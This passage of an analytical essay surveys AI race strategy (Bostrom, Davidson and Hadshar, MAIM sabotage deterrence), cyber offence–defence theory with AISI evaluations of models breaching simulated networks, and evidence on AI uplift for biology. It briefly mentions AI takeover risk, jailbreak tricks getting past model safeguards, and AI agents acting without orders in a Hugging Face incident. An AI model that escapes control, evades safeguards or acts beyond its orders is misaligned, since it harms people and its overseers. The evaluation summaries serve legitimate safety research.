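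He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He argues that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, although he supports slowing the most dangerous technologies. Changing people's motives would help little against Type 1 threats, because nobody knows how few attackers would be enough. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning six powers of ten, and that there are already enough potential attackers to meet even the highest figure. Halving the number of potential attackers would lower it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which would remove about 5% of the risk. If the range were three powers of ten, halving would remove about 10%.

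That leaves policing and global governance. Against a severe Type 1 threat, a state might have to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that each person wears round the neck. AI would analyse the recordings and pass suspicious ones to human officers. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. If a single attack could kill billions, one state that refused to monitor its people this way would endanger all the others, so some institution would have to compel it. Type 2a threats also need global governance, because states themselves are the danger. Both systems would take years to build, but a black ball might allow only days, so he suggests it may be necessary to prepare the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused.

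### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom doesn't recommend fitting everyone with a tag today. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the hypothesis, complains that critics often miss this, and notes that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if something like a single attack killing billions becomes possible.

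That defence is fair, but it doesn't remove the danger posed by the authority itself. Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would be a single point of failure, but he doesn't try to weigh these dangers against the benefits. His argument doesn't require the authority to be legitimate either. He writes that, in theory, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution in an emergency. The argument therefore fits a national project as well as a world body, and many people who would accept a world body would refuse a national project.

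Buterin proposes building protection. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable, but he thinks that for some technologies attack may keep the advantage permanently. They therefore disagree mainly about how often attack will keep that advantage.

It also matters whether people can recognise a black ball before they draw it. In Bostrom's original picture every draw is a surprise, but he allows that the balls might have different textures that hint at their colour. The better the clues, the more a government can achieve with narrow controls. For example, he suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, so that laboratories don't need their own machines. Licensing frontier training runs would be a similar measure for AI.

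A central AI laboratory could itself create a dangerous technology. If nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, it makes little difference whether a company or a consortium builds it. MAGIC's rule of stopping until there is proof of safety addresses this risk, but the rule would be hard to keep if members expected large profits or suspected a secret rival.

### One Western project or several

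Supporters of a national project expect it to end racing between American companies, protect the models better and allow the country to slow down. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Davidson and Hadshar examine each claim and conclude that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

A single project would have no other Western project to race against, although teams inside it might still compete. But regulation could also restrain racing between companies. Competition sometimes improves safety, since companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

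The race with China would also remain. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of its effect. Suppose five companies with moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5) become two national projects, each of which considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), while μ stays at 2. If every team knows all capabilities, the risk of disaster falls only from 45% to 42%. If no team knows any capabilities, it falls from 20% to zero. The first case is closer to the situation in 2026, so merging might reduce the risk only slightly if it made the remaining rivals more hostile.

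A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best security methods. Davidson and Hadshar reply that it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects together. They think it would be better at keeping models away from ordinary criminals than at stopping China, which would try harder to steal from a national project. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies, though they say they are not experts on this.

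Hausenloy and colleagues are more optimistic about secrecy. They point out that the US military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But it didn't keep the secret from Soviet spies, who Bostrom notes helped the Soviet bomb programme, though it would have succeeded without them within another year or two. The security problems that Anthropic found and fixed in its own systems in 2026 suggest that private security has been weak, but also that a company can improve it without becoming part of the government.

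Whether a single project would have room to slow down depends on the size of the American lead. By pooling the West's computing power, the project could extend that lead and have time to stop at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. If pooling added three months to a six-month lead and China's response took away four, the lead would shrink to five months. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

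Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, from the same series, suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI progress were fast enough afterwards. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of an AI takeover below 10%. Someone who thinks it much higher might accept more concentration of power, but only if a single project made a takeover less likely. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that it would, because they expect China to speed up in response.

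They also dispute the common claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could share the revenue and both cover their costs. A government could also stop the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. And governments can work closely with companies without merging them, as they do with defence contractors.

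### The Manhattan Trap

Davidson and Hadshar treat China's reaction as one uncertainty among several, but Katzke and Futerman base their whole case on it. The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, and argue only that anyone who accepts both should not want a race.

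If the assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. If they could spy on it, they would steal enough to erase the American lead. If they couldn't, they would have a reason to attack before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. Rivals might not realise that superintelligence matters, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. Or China might believe it could still win, but in such a close race neither side would have time to spare for safety.

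A country that avoided war would still have to control the system it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in capability, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere with it. A fast jump also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. If the country did control it, the few people in charge could dominate their fellow citizens.

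They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a treaty could work even if verification were far from perfect.

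The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 8, a state would hold back only if it thought the chance of its rival doing the same was more than one in three. If it were above 10, the state would race whatever its rival did, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. A government that trusts its engineers and wants to dominate might well put the payoff that high.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a rational government that chooses to race. It believes that its own project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. Katzke and Futerman reply that both governments would do better to agree to stop, which is true only if each believes the other is afraid enough to keep the agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues,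 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that can't agree to stop may still be able to threaten each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence would first spy on the project and secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could use cyberattacks to disable the data centres' power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb them. If each side expects this response, neither gains by seeking sole control. They think the great powers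 are already in this position, so a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite sabotage.

Unlike the parties to Plan A, who publish their research, governments under MAIM would have to judge each other's progress mainly by spying. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but a government sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds. The most important progress may be in software, which satellites cannot photograph. A government that strikes too early may start a war over a harmless project. With recursive self-improvement, the time between a clear warning and the rival's success could be very short.

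Sabotage may also achieve too little. A rival that loses a data centre can continue elsewhere from a copy of the weights. Katzke and Futerman observe that strict security tends to concentrate a project, which makes a single attack more effective. This would suit MAIM, since the threat works only if each side remains vulnerable. But a government that expects sabotage has good reason to scatter its data centres or put them underground.

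Another danger is war. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited, especially a non-nuclear one, which would make a strike more tempting. In one war game they cite, states that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, though real leaders might be more cautious than players in a game. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in 2025 that the proposal needed changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

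### What Washington has centralised

The US government's main step towards central control in 2026 was the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among the force's other leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

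Despite its name and membership, it has little direct power over AI companies. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it will not be an AI research laboratory, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration isn't presenting it as a conventional regulator. It coordinates the work of federal agencies and consults companies, religious organisations and other groups. It also has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's proper role, so the report is due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Cybernews reports that its charter calls for ways to improve incident response under "existing authorities", so any new power to license or stop training would have to come from elsewhere.

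Its stated aim is closer to that of a national project. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with the dangers. In Katzke and Futerman's terms, he appears to think winning alone is worth a great deal. An international laboratory seems even further off. Cybernews reports that on 29 September Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, although their governments had just agreed to a dialogue.

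The frontier models therefore remained with the companies, and at the end of November Amodei's licensing-style law was still only a proposal.

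## The offence–defence balance and the evidence from cybersecurity

The case for giving Washington new powers over frontier models depends partly on how well people can defend themselves once such models spread. Cybersecurity provides the best evidence because it has a worked-out theory, repeated tests of AI models and a long record of real attacks.

### Why more effort can help attackers first

Scholars of war have often treated the offence–defence balance as a fixed ratio of spending at which attack overcomes defence. If $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, then $6 million should overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* why this ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little good, because the attacker can go round it. If both sides double their budgets, the defender can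 finish the wall, and the same ratio of spending now favours defence.

They find a similar pattern in the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that a program's makers and users don't yet know about. An attacker can exploit any flaw it finds that the defender has missed. At first, more searching on both sides helps the attacker, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws. But a program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender that keeps getting better at searching eventually finds nearly all of them and leaves the attacker almost none to exploit.

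Some invented numbers illustrate this. A program has *N* = 100 flaws. Attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *x*, independently of each other, and the defender repairs everything it finds. A flaw is usable if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). The chance of at least one usable hole is therefore

1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))^*N*.

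| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (*x*) | Chance of at least one usable hole | Usable holes on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 1 |
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | 25 |
| 0.99 | 63% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 10% | 0.1 |

The figures are symmetrical, but the defender gains little until it finds almost every flaw. The chance of at least one hole stays above 99% as the share of flaws the defender finds rises from 5% to 95%, and it drops below half only when that share exceeds 99.3%. Defensive tools could therefore improve for years without any visible gain in security, and an observer might wrongly conclude that defence was hopeless.

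The average number of holes falls sooner, from 25 at *x* = 0.5 to nine at *x* = 0.9. This matters when an attacker needs more than one hole. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear site used four zero-days in Windows. If an attacker needs any four usable holes, its chance of having them at *x* = 0.99 is about 2%, compared with 63% if it needs only one. Layers of protection that force an attacker to find several flaws therefore give the defender an advantage sooner.

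Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the flaws an attacker finds are unrelated to those the defender finds, and that nobody adds new flaws during the search. AI could make both assumptions false. If attacker and defender use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But programmers who use AI write more code, which may contain new flaws.

The pattern doesn't hold in every kind of conflict either. If each incoming missile faces one interceptor that hits 80% of the time, on average two missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. Growth on both sides helps the attacker at every scale, because the defender can't add enough interceptors to stop every missile. A software maker is better placed, since a single fix can close a vulnerability to every attacker.

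### When defenders find flaws but repair few

Suppose instead that the defender repairs only a share *r* of the flaws it finds. The attacker can then use any flaw it finds that the defender missed or left open, so each flaw is usable with probability *x*(1 − *rx*). The table shows the average number of usable flaws out of 100.

| *x* | Defender repairs all it finds | Repairs 90% | Repairs half |
|---|---|---|---|
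| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 11 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10 | 50 |

If the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, better search on both sides keeps increasing the number of usable holes until both find everything. A defender that repairs 90% still has about ten holes when its search is almost perfect. At *x* = 0.999, a defender that repairs 99% of what it finds has a 67% chance of leaving at least one usable hole, compared with 10% for one that repairs everything it finds.

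This also limits the value of having the best model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that a lead in capability may give little protection when a field nears its performance ceiling, because a better model then adds little. In the example, search reaches its ceiling as *x* approaches 1, and the outcome then depends on repairs.

### What AI models can now attack

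AISI stages its simulated attacks on test networks called "ranges". In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step break-in, called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

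Progress since then has been fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also estimates the length of hacking task, measured in human expert time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks of 16 minutes at that success rate. A year of growth would raise this to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

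Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't say by how much because only six of its tasks lasted eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed them all every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the best models can do.

AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive research. The network has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that detects attacks on individual machines. AISI did not plant a way in. The model has to steal the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest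 cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder reports that it had achieved the best result on The Last Ones. The extra defences thus stopped a very capable model from July but not its successor from September.

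Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems without having to break in first. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, and no security team was watching. Most real companies also rely on cloud services, which the range lacked. But AISI calls its findings a lower bound, and Help Net Security notes that better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the results.

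The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also warned that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, and perhaps probable, that the newest models could break into some British organisations by themselves.

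OpenAI's own rating also supports this. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days and turn them into working attacks on many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. It now rates both Astra models Critical, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI wrote the threshold and applied it to its own product, but Zero Energy provides some independent support, since the models received only a goal and devised their own methods.

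Tests by the security company Irregular are more mixed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measures attacks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Astra succeeded 63% of the time on easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of the time on medium ones, compared with 15%. But it was no better at evading detection, and it never succeeded against fully hardened targets. "Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of difficulty, so success against Zero Energy doesn't imply success against the best-protected systems.

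The versions that OpenAI sells have safeguards. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get round its rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still succeeded, though OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse.

### How quickly defenders repair flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested automated repair in a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built AI systems that searched software for 70 planted flaws. The systems found 54 (77%) and repaired 43 of those, at $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. A year earlier the teams had found 37% of the flaws.

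The number of flaws an attacker can exploit depends heavily on whether it finds the same ones as the defenders. Suppose an attacker also finds 54 flaws. If they are the same 54 that the teams found, it can exploit the 11 that the teams left unrepaired. If it finds 54 at random, it can expect to exploit about 21. The contest had no attackers, so it can't establish which case is more realistic.

Writing the fix is usually not the slowest part of patching a flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a figure from Project Zero, Google's team that looks for zero-days. Google says software makers met the team's 90-day deadline, including extensions, for 96.9% of the flaws it reported.

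Users often take much longer to install the patch. A British government survey cited by Murphy and Stone found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. This delay leaves computers open to attack. In 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch, the WannaCry program spread through hundreds of thousands of Windows computers and caused more than $4 billion of losses.

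The credit agency Equifax responded faster, patching most of its systems within days of a warning, but it overlooked an old web application. Two months later, intruders got in through that application and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Auditors had told the company years earlier to keep an accurate list of its equipment and software.

AI lets attackers exploit such delays sooner, because turning a published fix into an attack now takes less skill. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes how one of its two authors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the code's public change history to exploit several serious published flaws within hours. That model is far weaker than those of 2026. For systems that must stay connected to the internet, the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days.

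AI can do more for defenders than find flaws. It can keep a list of every machine and program in a company, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. It can check new code before release, as when Google's AI found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders, because defenders control the network and an intruder has to do something noticeable to steal or destroy data. Haigh likewise thinks attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, but Diario TI quotes him warning that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

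Early access gives defenders a head start, but its length varies. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but said it would reach all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers "over the coming days". A few days may be enough for a browser maker that updates its users' machines automatically, but that is too short for a business that takes more than two weeks to install a patch.

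Some companies can make many repairs quickly when they choose to, as Anthropic did while it delayed training its next model. But the figure of 18,000 repairs is Anthropic's own count, and few organisations have its money, engineers or access to unreleased models.

### Why hospitals and small firms may lose

Murphy and Stone argue that the offence–defence balance is of little use for understanding most organisations, because it assumes that defenders respond to the risk, as Google does. The organisations they call "trailing-edge" run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They range from small healthcare and education providers to large companies such as Equifax. In terms of the worked example, these organisations have a low *r*, and better search tools won't help them until they raise it.

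Many of them have escaped so far because attacking them wasn't worth the effort. Suppose an attack on a small clinic has a 5% chance of producing a $10,000 ransom, so it is worth $500 on average. A criminal who has to pay a skilled hacker $2,000 won't bother. If a model can do the same work for $168, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the attack becomes profitable, and the criminal can repeat it against thousands of clinics. (The ransom, its probability and the hacker's fee are invented, and a criminal would also need a way round the safeguards.)

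AI weakens two other restraints. People without technical training can launch attacks if a model guides them or does the work itself. Investigators may also find it harder to identify the attacker, because they look for habits, such as reused code or regular working hours, that an AI need not have. An AI system acting without orders, like OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident, might not respond to profit or the fear of prison.

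Owners of old equipment also often can't repair it. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a program that protects internet traffic. The repair was simple, and web servers received it quickly. But the same program was inside industrial control systems and network equipment, whose owners had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to test and release an update. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, the update never came. Haigh advises organisations to take exposed old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them. For a hospital, this may mean giving up a working scanner or disconnecting it from patient records.

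Many companies start spending on security only after an attack. Murphy and Stone think this will work badly if many are attacked at once, because they will all need the same scarce specialists and the improvements can take years. A company that is attacked also doesn't bear all the losses. WannaCry severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day, and a 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of petrol across the American South.

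Cloud services can partly help weaker organisations. When a provider repairs its service, every customer benefits without doing anything, and AI should make such repairs cheaper. A hospital that moves its records to a well-run provider can get much of the protection of a large technology firm, but it then depends on that provider and still has to look after its own machines.

Murphy and Stone recommend that every organisation put one senior person in charge of security, list all its equipment and measure how long patches take to reach every machine. They want governments to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligent security, and to subsidise inspections for small firms. A right to sue would change large companies more than small ones, which may not know about the law or have enough money to pay damages.

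Their forecast dates from 2025, and the evidence since then is incomplete. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget adds that an AI-assisted attack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. These are large institutions, so the cases don't show whether attackers have begun to target small firms more often. They also don't show how much of the damage the attackers could have done without AI.

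### What the evidence doesn't measure

The most important limitation of AISI's ranges is that they have no active security team, so they can't show whether a model would finish an attack before someone noticed and disconnected the machines it was using. AISI also didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a skilled human attacker, who might supply the initial access or stop the models from making obvious mistakes.

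On the defensive side, the theory depends heavily on the share of flaws that defenders repair, but public counts mostly cover discovery. The surge in disclosed flaws during 2026 may reflect better defence, more dangerous software or both, and the count doesn't measure how many machines have been patched. A useful measure would track a sample of serious flaws from discovery until no vulnerable machines remain, with separate results for cloud providers, hospitals and small firms.

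Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested comparing the flaws that different automated tools find, to see how much the discoveries of attackers and defenders overlap. How quickly AI-written code adds new flaws also matters. Murphy and Stone expect AI review to reduce the number of flaws per line, but because people will write more lines, they take no position on whether the total will fall.

### What this implies for each strategy

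The case for unchecked development is strongest where customers can see and pay for security. Large technology companies already spend heavily on defence and can use new models quickly. The case is much weaker for hospitals and small firms, because part of the harm from attacks falls on their patients and customers, and because competition encourages AI companies to give defenders only a short head start. The evidence therefore supports development at market speed for some defenders, but not for society as a whole.

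In theory, the prospects for defensive acceleration are good in the long run but poor before then. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking who has the advantage is probably not very useful, because the aim is to push the balance towards defence either way. That is good advice for a software maker, but a government choosing between strategies also needs to know whether this effort can succeed in time. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy result during 2027. With so little time, paying to install patches and replace old equipment would probably achieve more than paying for another tool to find flaws.

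A pause would stop models from improving, but both sides could still search harder with the models they have. It could also leave the world at a point where many holes are still usable. In the worked example, 25 remain at *x* = 0.5 even if the defender repairs everything it finds. A pause would most help organisations whose repairs are slow for reasons that better AI can't fix, such as a shortage of staff or a scanner that needs a new supplier. Pacing would give them some of this benefit by postponing the next jump in attackers' abilities.

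Centralised control could help by keeping the best tools away from attackers. If a program has 100 flaws, and the defender finds and fixes 90% of them while the attacker finds only 10%, the attacker is left with one usable flaw on average, compared with nine if both find 90%. Early access under defensive acceleration has the same effect while it lasts. A central authority could make it last longer, but it could also keep flaws secret for its own use. The US National Security Agency knew for years about the Windows flaw that WannaCry later exploited, and warned Microsoft only after hackers had obtained the agency's method of attack.

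## Attack and defence in biology

A software maker can fix a flaw for every user with a single update, but nobody can protect a whole population from a pathogen that way. Someone has to make and deliver each dose of vaccine, while the pathogen copies itself at no further expense to the attacker. Suppose infections double every three days (an invented figure). In a hundred days they could double 33 times, in principle enough to turn one case into 8.6 billion. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but acting early still helps a great deal. At the assumed rate, noticing an outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of a million gives defenders ten doublings, or about a month, more to respond.

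Defenders do have one advantage over software makers, because they don't have to stop every infection. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so several imperfect defences can together end an outbreak that none of them could end alone. If the average is three, two measures that each halve transmission bring it down to 0.75. If it is 12, as it might be for a very contagious disease, four such measures are needed.

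### The argument that attackers have the advantage

The study that Bengio and colleagues cite for the view that offence is currently favoured in biology is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises its reasoning as five asymmetries, four of which favour the attacker:

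- Pathogens spread exponentially, while vaccines have to go through discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
- An attack is cheap compared with vaccines, stockpiles and response teams, which governments have to pay for indefinitely.
- More than 1,500 pathogens are known to infect people. An attacker can pick one, along with the time and place, but defenders have to prepare for all of them.
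- An attacker who fails can try again, while one failure by the defenders could be catastrophic.

The fifth favours defence, because governments, companies and universities have more money and better laboratories than people who must work in secret. Aveggio and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

The list gives the direction of each asymmetry but not its size, so offence doesn't necessarily have the advantage just because four of the five favour it. Two of those four also depend on the kind of defence. The number of pathogens is a serious problem for vaccines, which usually work against one disease, but much less of a problem for clean air, which protects against nearly anything that spreads through the air. The claim that defenders must never fail is too strong if they can contain an outbreak after it starts, and a failed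 plot may end in arrest. The case for offence is strongest when the world relies mainly on medicine, as it roughly does now.

According to the forum essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, Amodei also sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. Defensive acceleration is based on the hope that technology can do this.

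### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

AI models do very well on written tests of biology. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But laboratory work also takes manual skill and practical judgement, which a written test can't measure.

The largest public experiment on this question is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff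 who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. They also grew cells about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

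Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit, though a benefit is more likely. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing each of the 22 tracked steps except one.

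The trial had less statistical power than planned. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the low success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. So the main result doesn't show that AI was useless, even in 2025.

The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make fewer of the kinds of errors that held participants back. Users are also getting better at asking for help, and AI agents can now operate biological software and laboratory equipment themselves. They therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, so the trial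 left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt.

Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the remaining evidence is the developers' own assessments. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The trial concerned beginners, while Anthropic's finding concerns well-resourced actors. A model might do little for a beginner who can't keep cells alive but a great deal for a trained team, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about which group AI helps more.

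Besides chatbots, specialised AI tools that design proteins or predict how pathogens behave are a concern, and many are free to download. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5% were fully open source, which is about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. Another survey found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools.

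### Esvelt's programme: delay, detect, defend

The most complete plan for biological defence is set out in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2022, Esvelt expected that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to obtain the information needed to start a pandemic. He argues that a combination of measures could make a country almost immune to such an attack for a small fraction of its defence budget.

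| Measure | Estimated cost in 2022 | What was missing in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | No government spending | A rule that all suppliers must screen |
| Early detection | Under $1 billion a year for all 328 US ports of entry; tens of millions for a basic global network | The network itself |
| Protective equipment | Under $300 per person | A respirator that people would wear all day |
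| Germicidal light | $10,000–20,000 a year per 100 square metres | Safety studies, trials of its effect on transmission, and efficient lamps |

Screening belongs to the first stage, delay. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check both the order and the customer. Members of an industry consortium already do this voluntarily, at considerable expense, which gives an advantage to competitors who don't. Esvelt, who co-founded SecureDNA, a foundation that develops screening technology, estimates that secure screening by every supplier would cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. If the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere across six powers of ten, as in the earlier example from Bostrom's argument, a hundredfold cut would cover two of the six and remove about a third of the risk.

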